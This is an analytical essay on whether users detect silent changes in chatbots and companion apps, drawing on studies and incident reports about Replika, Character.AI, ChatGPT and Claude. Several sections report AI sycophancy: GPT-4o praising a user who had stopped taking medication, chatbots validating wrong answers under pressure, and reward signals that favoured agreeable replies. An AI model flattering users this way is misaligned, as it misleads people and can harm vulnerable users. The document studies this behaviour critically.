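Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its standing instructions. One was told to agree with and validate the user, even if that made its answers less accurate. A milder version of this could gently raise concerns. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence. The ordinary version received no special instructions.

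In an automated test, a simulated user kept pressing each version of the chatbot to accept a wrong answer. The ordinary version ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time, the strongly sycophantic one 8.7% and the objective one 81.9%. On about 12,000 questions without this pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 55%. Someone who asks a neutral question and accepts the answer would therefore not notice the difference. She would have to argue for an answer she knew was wrong to see how easily the chatbot gives in.

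Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three political questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of the four versions. Ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and the strongly sycophantic one. For respect, the adjusted estimates differed by only about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. People were, however, less satisfied with the objective version, rating it 3.76 on average, against 4.41 for the ordinary one. Another 198 people used the versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly either.

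The experiment does not show that users would fail to notice if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 60% to 9%. Those figures come from the automated test, while the participants discussed questions of opinion with no correct answer. Each participant also used only one version, so there was no change to notice. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable. On one test of agreement, it sided with the user 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the strongly sycophantic version.

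The ratings suggest that the direction of a change matters. Users may have little reason to complain if an update makes a chatbot more flattering, but if it makes the chatbot franker, they may like it less and ask what has happened. A drop in satisfaction would then signal greater honesty, but not increased flattery.

### Flattery that people call objective

Users' descriptions of a chatbot are not a reliable sign of flattery either. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people talked to an AI about a real conflict in their lives. The AI had instructions to treat half of them as justified in their behavior and the other half as unjustified. Those it treated as justified were more convinced they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends,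 trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

When participants described the AI in their own words, some called the flattering version "objective", "fair" or unbiased, and such remarks were about equally common for both versions. Neither version was impartial, since one was instructed to take the user's side and the other to take the opposite side. An owner's feeling that her assistant is honest and impartial is therefore weak evidence that it is. This experiment also compared separate groups of people, so it measured the effects of flattery but did not test whether anyone would notice an increase in it.

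People can tell AI conversational styles apart when they try them in quick succession. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, labeled only A, B and C. Of these participants, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic AI. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Participants knew they were trying different systems, so the study did not test whether they would notice an unannounced switch.

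In a study in the same paper, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of these AIs over three weeks or used none of them. Users' ratings of how much their AI had validated or challenged them differed between the versions as the researchers intended, so users can recognize a flattering style if asked about it directly.

They also perceived a change that had not occurred. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI and people with the neutral one both came to feel slightly more understood by it, although the model was a fixed snapshot and each conversation began without memory of earlier ones. This resembles the improvement that people saw in the unchanging text program. If an owner feels that her companion app has got to know her better, she may be the one who has changed.

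To find out whether people notice a chatbot becoming more flattering, researchers could give everyone the ordinary version for a week, secretly switch half of them to a more sycophantic one, and then ask everyone whether the chatbot had changed. If 60% of the switched group and 40% of the others reported a change (a d′ of about 0.5), about 76 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. All the chatbot studies described here had more participants than that.

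Outside the laboratory, some users do notice when an AI becomes more flattering, as the public backlash against OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o showed. But such complaints are evidence only of changes that users correctly noticed, not of how often they miss a change or report one that didn't happen.

### Slanted advice and hidden advertising

A chatbot could also begin to favor one side of a political question, or the products of a company that pays for it. Users may miss this change for much the same reason they miss flattery, because each answer can look sensible on its own. They could see the slant only by comparing the answers with those the chatbot would have given before.

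In the political discussions in Naveed and Fain's experiment, participants changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version of the chatbot they had. A person who noticed that she had changed her mind therefore could not have deduced from this what instructions the chatbot was following. But people who talked to the objective version moved further toward disagreeing with the statement under discussion than people who talked to the ordinary one, even though Naveed and Fain had not told the objective version to oppose any policy.

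Advertising hidden in recommendations would also be hard to spot because people seldom ask for the same recommendation twice. Suppose an assistant used to suggest a certain brand of vacuum cleaner to 30% of the people who asked, and after a secret deal suggests it to 60%. Even someone who knew the old rate would need about 15 recommendations to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. She would conclude that the assistant had changed if at least eight of them named the brand. Most people buy a vacuum cleaner once in several years and get one recommendation, which would have had a 30% chance of naming that brand even without the deal.

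If paid recommendations were labeled, owners would not need to do such counting. Without labels, they would do better to pool the answers they receive than to examine their own more closely. Fifteen people who each asked once could, in principle, notice a pattern that none of them could detect alone. This comparison works only if the assistant does not tailor its suggestions to each person.

### Memories that may make an assistant more agreeable

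Flattery could also grow without an update. An assistant that remembers a person's opinions, worries and past decisions has more information it could use to tell her what she wants to hear. Ibrahim and colleagues mention recent evidence that personalization may directly amplify sycophancy, but their experiments do not test this because their AIs kept no memories between conversations. They also suggest that an assistant with detailed memories might make people feel understood even without flattering them, which would make it hard for users to distinguish the effects of memory from those of flattery.

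If memories do have this effect, the result would be drift, with the assistant becoming a little more agreeable with each stored detail.

On some products, the owner may be able to turn memory off, which she can't do with most other causes of drift. She could then ask the same question with and without it, preferably several times, since the answers vary by chance. This would let her compare two versions of the system on the same input, much as users of the portrait website could with their button.

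## What users of companion apps and chatbots noticed after updates

Few users make such a comparison. Most notice a change when an ordinary conversation goes differently from usual, and some then describe it in a forum or an app-store review. Many have used their product for months, unlike most participants in laboratory studies. But nobody asks forum members whether they noticed a change during weeks when the product stayed the same, so the proportion of their reports that are false alarms is unknown.

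### The Replika update of February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content in the app. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, without telling them. Paying subscribers whose companions had previously flirted and "sexted" back now got the reply "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka allowed anyone who had signed up before 1 February to return to the earlier version.

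To see how users reacted, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 archived posts by 3,784 people from Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. The posts dated from January and February 2023, and the researchers used automatic classifiers to sort them by mood. Daily posts rose from 93 before the update to 374 after it, with negative posts rising from 23 to 141 and positive ones from 24 to 60. Many of the apparently joyful posts contained irony, nostalgia or tips for getting around the new filter.

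The mood of a forum changes for many reasons, so the researchers also looked at two other periods. The daily share of negative posts was 11 percentage points higher after 3 February 2023 than before. It fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022, and by 4 points around the June 2023 launch of a feature called Ask Replika. These comparisons partly make up for the missing "no change" condition, because users did not become gloomier every February or after every update. Since a gloomy post does not necessarily report a change, two of the researchers read 100 posts that the classifier had labeled sad. They found that 65 openly expressed sadness, and 60 traced it to a change in the companion.

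Many users noticed a silent update, but it was an easy one to notice. The companion now refused erotic role-play, which it had always engaged in, with a blunt stock reply. A subscriber who often used the feature could tell after a few attempts that something was wrong.

Users had much more trouble finding out why the change had happened and how long it would last. They also disagreed about its extent. People on the free version, which had never included erotic role-play, also wrote that their Replika's personality had changed. The new filters may have affected them too, or they may have read the forum and started looking for differences. Their posts alone are not enough to tell which.

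### How people react to updates they only imagine

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update. In one, 320 people read either that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together, or that it thought and acted as before. Some people in each group also read that they could return to the original companion.

People who imagined that an update had made their companion cold rated their sense of mourning at 51 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, or 39 if they had the option to return to the old version. Among those whose companion had not changed, the option raised mourning from 8 to 16. The researchers suspect that it made people wonder whether the update had changed something hidden. If they are right, an offer meant to reassure people can lead them to suspect a change on less evidence. An owner who reads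 that she can return to the old Alexa may then find more differences in the new one than there are.

Improvements can also make a companion seem like a different one. In another experiment, 302 users rated how much an update had disrupted the companion's identity. The average rating was 18 out of 100 when the companion thought and acted as before, but 46 when it had become better at understanding language and staying on topic. It was 57 when the companion could now talk to thousands more people at once and be in love with hundreds of them.

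The researchers described each update to participants, so nobody in these experiments had to detect a change. The researchers acknowledge that their questions may have drawn attention to changes people would not have noticed on their own. The results concern how people feel once they know or suspect that a companion has changed.

### Star ratings for Character.AI

App-store reviews offer a longer record than the two months of Replika posts. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, gathered 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, from May 2023 to September 2025. They matched each review to the version of the app that was current when the user posted it. Then they compared the average star rating of each version with that of the one before:

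Δ = average rating of this version − average rating of the previous version

They called a version a "shock" if Δ was more than 0.3 in either direction on the five-star scale. They chose this threshold partly because the average size of the change between versions was about 0.3. This makes it a poor way to pick out unusual versions, since about 42% of all versions would count as shocks if the changes followed a bell curve centered on zero.

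Chance could also produce many of these changes, depending on how many reviews each version received, which Munira and Manikonda do not report. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, a plausible figure when most people give either five stars or one. With 32 reviews per version, the average change due to chance alone would be

0.8 × 1.5 × √(2/32) ≈ 0.3

With 1,000 reviews per version, the typical difference in average rating due to chance would be only about 0.05 stars. A better rule would account for the number of reviews. To stand out from chance at roughly the usual 5% level, a change would have to exceed about 0.75 stars with 32 reviews per version, but only about 0.13 stars with 1,000.

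Even a change in ratings too large to be explained by chance may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because the study does not follow individuals and each version has its own set of reviewers. If the share of one-star reviews rises by 7.5 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews falls by the same amount, the average drops by 0.3 stars. This could happen just because more of the people who were already unhappy decided to write reviews.

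The version number is also an imperfect guide to what users experienced, because Character.AI can replace the model on its servers without releasing a new version of the app, or release a new version that uses the same model.

The reviews are better evidence of what people complain about than of which update caused the problem. Common themes in the 53,927 one- and two-star reviews were censorship, poor memory, repetition, login failures and advertising. Frequent phrases included "bring back old c.ai" and "worse every update". But average ratings rose and fell without a steady trend. Reviewers who said every update made the app worse were probably expressing general frustration as well as reporting what they observed.

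### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, with little warning, withdrew GPT-4o, the model many people had been talking to in ChatGPT. It brought GPT-4o back after users protested.

Some of the protesters regarded the model as a partner. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum of that name, written between December 2024 and August 2025. Of these posts, 36.7% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, and 1.6% mentioned one with Replika. An automatic grouping placed about 252 posts (16.73%) under coping with model updates and loss. One member found GPT-5 "kinda heartless" compared with GPT-4o. Another, who had been "happily married" to an AI for ten months, wrote that it had rejected her for the first time.

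Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, returned to the same forum in late 2025. They analyzed 41,867 posts and comments, kept 43 careful survey responses and interviewed 13 people. Interviewees missed GPT-4o's humor and spontaneity, and several described the safety restrictions as silencing or censoring their companion. But some people preferred GPT-5. One was glad the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic", which suggests that users can notice the same change in tone and disagree about whether it is a loss.

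Many people without AI partners were also displeased. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analyzed 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI systems. GPT-5 had the worst reception of all OpenAI's releases. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. Users complained about lost features, disrupted writing and coding work, and inconsistent answers. Opinion partly recovered when OpenAI released GPT-5.1.

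These reactions are weak evidence about whether people would have noticed an unannounced switch, because the new model had a new name and the forums were full of discussion about it. Posts closely follow announcements, sometimes before users have the new features. After GPT-4o launched in 2024, the topic that grew most, by 19.4 percentage points, was the gap between expectations and reality, as users asked why they could not yet use the live voice and video they had seen demonstrated.

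A rise in negative posts may also be unrelated to how a model behaves. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the share of negative posts rose by 16 points, largely because errors and downtime kept new users from trying it.

Events after GPT-4o's return are more informative about silent changes. One forum member wrote that ChatGPT "hasn't been the same" since then and would hardly go further than a kiss. The model had the same name as before, but users could not check whether it was the old snapshot with the old filters. OpenAI also introduced a system that sent some emotionally sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen, so at least some of the switches users suspected were real. Lee and colleagues found 60 discussions of such rerouting, which were worded more negatively than those on any other topic in the forum.

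OpenAI later retired GPT-4o. Pataranutaporn, Lee, Rahimzadeh and their colleagues had all finished collecting data by the end of 2025, before the retirement, so they recorded how people prepared for the loss but not how they experienced it. Users saved conversations, wrote down their companion's personality and moved it to other companies' models. One of Lee's interviewees said that hers said all the same things on Grok, xAI's chatbot, but was "maybe a little less poetic". Because the retirement was announced, it doesn't test whether people notice a change. So far, only the users themselves have judged whether a companion rebuilt on another model seems the same.

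### Reports of drift

Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe members who felt their companion's personality drift even when the model version had not changed. One wrote that whenever he came back after some time away, his companion felt "kinda...different", but he could not say how.

The paper reports that such posts make up 22.22% of the discussions about model updates and loss, or about 56 posts, but this figure is doubtful. It gives the same percentage for ways of preserving a companion, and the five subtopics other than drift already add up to 100%. The posts are good evidence that some people perceive drift, but not a reliable basis for estimating how many.

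Rahimzadeh and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. OpenAI released no new flagship model in the roughly 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, yet posts about its systems became steadily more negative. OpenAI may have made smaller changes in that time. Users may also have grown more demanding, compared ChatGPT with newer rivals or discovered more of its weaknesses. But users do not inevitably become more critical of every chatbot over time. The negative share of posts about Anthropic's Claude fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025.

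A companion can also seem to change because the user has changed. According to Lee and colleagues, companions commonly mirrored their users' interests, and one interviewee thought her companion had learned its flirtatious manner from her. A person who writes shorter or sadder messages during a hard month may get different replies from the same model. If the app stores memories, those replies may affect later conversations.

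### The cues users name

Refusals and restrictions were the most common signs of change in the forum data. Lee and colleagues' software classified 283 discussions as reactions to model changes and limitations. Two thirds of these were about refusals, safety restrictions or rerouting, and 22% were about other changes in how companions responded. These shares are approximate because the software's labels matched human ones in only 78% of a sample.

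Replika users have learned to recognize text that does not seem to come from their companion. *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025) describes how users associate typos, slang, humor and playfulness with a real companion, and formal, standardized language with the company behind it. Certain words trigger scripted replies, sometimes in a legal tone, and users teach one another to identify, trigger or avoid these scripts. A script is a useful clue because it stands out from the rest of the conversation, but a user who sees an old one for the first time may mistake it for a new restriction.

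Most of the other cues also have more than one possible explanation:

| Cue | What users reported | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Replika changes the subject; ChatGPT stops at a kiss | A new topic or wording that sets off an old filter |
| Tone and humor | GPT-5 seems colder or less spontaneous than GPT-4o | Random variation, or a change in the user's own tone |
| Memory | The companion has forgotten the relationship or a recent talk | A full memory, a deleted chat or a technical fault |
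| Repetition | Character.AI's characters use the same lines again and again | Long use, which makes old habits more noticeable |
| Length | Replies are longer or shorter after a switch of model | A different kind of question |
| Voice | The pitch or manner of speaking is new | A changed voice setting |

Pet names probably work in a similar way. Several of Lee's interviewees remembered when their companion first called them "wife" or "husband". Users would easily notice if a companion suddenly stopped using such a name, but a missing memory could cause this just as easily as a new model. None of these studies counted how often each cue came first or how often it correctly indicated a change.

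Users sometimes ask the companion whether it has changed. One forum member reported that GPT-5 had said it was not the same being as her earlier companions and would not pretend to be. The model was in fact new, but such an answer is weak evidence of a change. A chatbot can produce a convincing statement about its identity without comparing itself with an earlier version, and the user's question may suggest the answer.

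### Better at noticing, or readier to say so?

People who talk to the same companion every day have an advantage over other users in noticing changes because they know how it normally behaves, and some have kept records. One of Lee's interviewees kept a statement her companion had written about himself in case she needed to remind him of it. Many used "anchor words", phrases meant to bring back a familiar personality after an update. Using the same phrase every time also serves as a rough, unintended test. If a phrase that has always brought a certain kind of reply suddenly fails several times, the user has better evidence of a change than a general feeling that something is off.

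The same habits can hide a change. In the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, one member advised others to tell the companion whenever it drifted and to praise it when it got the tone right. A user who does this every day may correct a real decline before it becomes obvious. She may also mistake ordinary variation for drift because she is always looking for it.

However, close users do not always lean toward reporting a change. One of Lee's interviewees excused odd behavior as glitches because his companion was "a digital entity". Others preferred to let their companion's personality emerge over time, so they might see new behavior as something they had discovered about it. In signal detection terms, close use can move the criterion in either direction, and sensitivity (d′) may rise, fall or stay the same.

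None of these studies measured how often users report a change when nothing has changed, so they cannot separate users' ability to detect changes from their readiness to report them. Mohanty and colleagues' diary study cannot do so either, because the regular users of the portrait website knew which model was which.

On this evidence, long use probably helps people notice the abrupt loss of something they do often, but whether it helps them notice subtle changes in personality is unknown. Researchers could test this by showing long-time and new users 20 pairs of unlabeled replies, one from the old model and one from its successor, and asking which came from the old one. Someone guessing would have about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. If long-time users did much better than new ones, their experience would have made them better at detecting changes, not just more likely to suspect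 them.

Such a result might still not apply to home robots, whose behavior usually leaves no transcript that the owner can reread.

### The people who did not post

The broadest survey of such events, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), shows how selection shapes this evidence. It lists 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new filters, limits on chat history, model changes and the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In 20 of the 30 cases, the company did not give users adequate notice.

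Apart from shutdowns and other complete losses of access, the researchers listed only events with a documented negative reaction from users. The list therefore leaves out unannounced updates that nobody noticed, as well as those that people noticed and liked, so it does not show that users catch most unannounced changes. The only robot on the list is Moxie, a children's companion whose maker closed down, which families could notice without special skill.

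For 19 of the events, Do and colleagues could measure how the language in related Reddit forums changed. They compared the 90 days before each event with the 14 days after it, and used forums about films, mental health and Alexa to account for broader trends. In a typical case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by about 10%. The odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, though that estimate is less certain. Several reactions, including loneliness, were stronger when users had lost something that sustained the relationship, such as a model or a kind of conversation, than when it remained in a changed form. If this pattern holds, owners will get less warning from forums about a subtle shift in personality than about an outright loss.

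The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how many people noticed. De Freitas and colleagues put Replika's active users at 2.5 million, so the 3,784 people who posted in early 2023 were about 0.15% of them. The others may have missed the update, noticed it without minding, or minded without writing about it. Fifty complaints from 10,000 users could mean that 500 noticed and 10% of them posted, or that 5,000 noticed and 1% of them posted.

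Dramatic stories also get more attention on forums. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could download only the top-ranked posts, the ones members had responded to most. A post saying that a companion seemed the same after an update would have had little chance of being among them. People who gave up on their companion may have left the forum too.

A surge of similar complaints is still useful evidence for an owner, especially if it far exceeds the usual number, as it did with Replika. The evidence is strongest when people describe the same specific behavior before reading about it elsewhere. Once someone starts a thread asking whether everyone's companion has become colder, the replies are no longer independent, and a hundred of them may be much weaker evidence than ten separate reports.

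## Incidents whose cause was later made public

Complaints are easier to judge when the maker later discloses what it changed and when. The published cases are a biased sample, though, because companies seldom report on complaints that turned out to have no cause. These cases can show what people notice, how quickly and by which signal, but not the false-alarm rate.

### Flattery that passed OpenAI's tests

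On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

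The first people to sense the problem were some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said before the release that the new model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's automated tests of behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version while others kept the old one, those who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later said was wrong.

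That A/B test was close to the experiment missing from research on flattering chatbots. OpenAI knew which users had received the change and which had not. In such tests, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. If it had also asked both groups whether ChatGPT had changed lately, it would have had a hit rate from the users who received the change and a false-alarm rate from those who did not.

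*Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's guess about why the test misled the company. She suggested that a flattering answer probably wins when people compare two answers side by side, but that users come to hate flattery when they get it everywhere. This fits Naveed and Fain's experiment, in which people who used a strongly sycophantic chatbot for a short time rated it about as highly as the ordinary one. If Piper is right, people may need days of flattery before it starts to bother them.

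The examples that spread in public, however, were single absurd replies. In one screenshot that Nolan describes, a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful". In another, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, the chatbot appeared to be "proud" of someone for coming off their medication. Such replies are alarming even to someone who doesn't remember the old version, but one screenshot is weak evidence of a change because the old version might occasionally have written something similar. Many such screenshots appearing suddenly just after a release are much stronger evidence.

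Some complaints do not match the GPT-4o update. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* quotes a post of 18 April that calls ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". The rollout began six days later, so the post would be a false alarm if counted as a report of this update. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of" updates, so the writer may have correctly noticed an earlier update that made ChatGPT more flattering. Another post in the article, from 27 April, complains that GPT-4.1 is too cheery, but GPT-4.1 was a separate model that the update had not changed. Anyone counting complaints about flattery that April would have included both posts.

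OpenAI went back to the old version and described its replies as more balanced, which is good evidence that the update was responsible. Why the update had this effect is less certain. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. One added a reward signal, a score that steers a model during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, but it called this an early assessment.

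The second account is also relevant to the suspicion that stored memories make an assistant more agreeable. OpenAI had seen cases where a user's memories made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

Users had little official information about the update. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted on 26 April that there was no changelog. Altman had said that the update improved the model's personality, but admitted that it still "glazes too much" (slang for flattery). The public therefore knew that the personality had changed, but not how. OpenAI later said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

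### Faults that reached only some of Claude's users

OpenAI's update went to everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT within two days. The faults that degraded Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, in August and September 2025 affected a small and changing share of requests, and Anthropic took much longer to find them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives the company's account.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Two more faults appeared around 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes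 made the software discard the most probable next word, so Claude used a worse one.

A calculation shows why the first fault was hard for one person to notice in its early weeks. Suppose 2% of answers from the right servers are bad, and 50% from the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate of bad answers rises from 2% to about 2.4%. Someone who knew the old rate would need about 8,700 requests for an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the rate would be almost 10%, and about 40 requests would be enough, provided the fault lasted long enough to make them.

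The bad answers were also unevenly spread. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One person could therefore get a run of poor answers while a friend with the same model got none, and comparing notes would have confused them both. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A product that reached Claude through another company's cloud might hardly have been affected, since the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and below 0.0004% on Google's.

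Stray Thai characters are a much better signal than a general decline in quality. They almost never belong in an English answer, so even a newcomer can take a single case as a sign of a fault. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

Anthropic's existing tests had missed the decline because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic*. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Someone who presses the feedback button on a bad answer may therefore give the maker evidence it would not otherwise see.

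The complaints were also hard to interpret. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, which Anthropic wrote "created a confusing mix of reports". When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. A count of complaints can show that something has happened, but the maker also needs a dated list of its own changes, including ones it considers harmless, to find the cause.

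Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. In its status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the company said detailed reports from users had helped it identify and isolate the first two bugs it announced. The full account followed on 17 September.

Anthropic confirmed that the word-choice fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution. The same request might work once and fail the next time, and the fault could come and go depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. A user who repeated a question and got a good answer might have wrongly concluded that the model was working properly.

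Anthropic also denied ever lowering quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. If that is true, people who suspected such throttling had correctly noticed that Claude had become worse but were mistaken about the cause. This is a clear case of update opacity, and it affected Anthropic's engineers for weeks as well as its users.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

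Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Because the main product affected was Claude Code, many of the people who complained had more technical knowledge than the typical owner of a smart speaker or robot vacuum.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code did by default, because long pauses made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the change had slightly lowered performance and made waits much shorter. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could have known why, because a message inside the program explained the change. Anthropic later made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the new default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

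The change of 26 March was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some separately complained that they were reaching their usage limits faster than expected, which Anthropic believes had the same cause.

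This bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It was also hard for staff to reproduce, because an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most of their sessions. A maker can therefore honestly report that it sees nothing wrong if its staff test a different build from the one customers use. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. It now plans to have more of its employees use exactly the version that the public gets.

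On 16 April, after several weeks of tests had shown no harm, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's answers. Later, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

One user could hardly notice a drop of that size. If Claude had completed 80% of her tasks before and 77% after, she would have needed about 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and she had only four days. She could easily have noticed that the answers were shorter, but the instruction came with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which would have seemed the more obvious explanation.

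Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems at first. It credits people who sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. Such examples are useful because the maker can run them as tests on both versions.

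Anthropic also proposed different ways to catch such problems sooner in the two accounts. In 2025, it promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the systems serving the public. In 2026, it added tighter checks on changes to the system prompt and slower releases for any change that might make Claude less capable. Neither account states how many complaints Anthropic receives in a normal week, or how often a rise in complaints turns out not to reflect a real problem. With those figures, owners could judge how far to rely on a surge of complaints.

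### A habit that grew over several releases

None of these changes seemed gradual to users, although the routing fault worsened in steps. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more gradual change. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often.

OpenAI examined GPT-5.1's verbal habits after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

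Even a 175% increase in the use of a rare word can be hard to notice. If one reply in 1,000 had mentioned goblins before the increase, a person who read ten replies a day would have seen a mention about every 100 days, and about every 36 days afterwards. OpenAI could count the word across all its users' conversations, but it knew to check that word only because someone had noticed it while using the model.

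The increase in mentions of goblins did not seem alarming at the time. In March 2026, staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI checked where the mentions occurred. ChatGPT offered several personality styles, and one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

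OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. The words had also spread to replies in other styles, probably because some of the rewarded answers became training material for later models. A person who had never chosen the Nerdy style could therefore see the creature words with nothing in her settings to explain them.

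OpenAI retired the nerdy style in mid-March, and mentions of goblins fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against them to Codex, its programming tool. Outsiders saw the instruction before OpenAI explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post about the instruction by Ethan Mollick, dated 28 April. OpenAI published its account the next day, more than five months after it first counted the mentions.

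Like the Thai characters in Claude's answers, goblins are specific and usually rare, so people can remember them, search for them in old conversations and check whether others have seen them too. A slight increase in flattery matters far more, but it is harder to count.

### Speakers that reply when they should act

Google announced a large change, the replacement of Google Assistant with Gemini for Home, and followed it with many smaller ones. Google tells owners that the switch applies to every compatible device in the home, including devices they add later, and that they cannot switch back. After the switch, they have no speaker of their own on which to check whether the old assistant did better.

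Android Authority described an owner who asked a Nest Hub, Google's speaker with a screen, to define a word. Gemini replied with a complaint about translation instead. The writer thought the old assistant would have had no trouble with the request.

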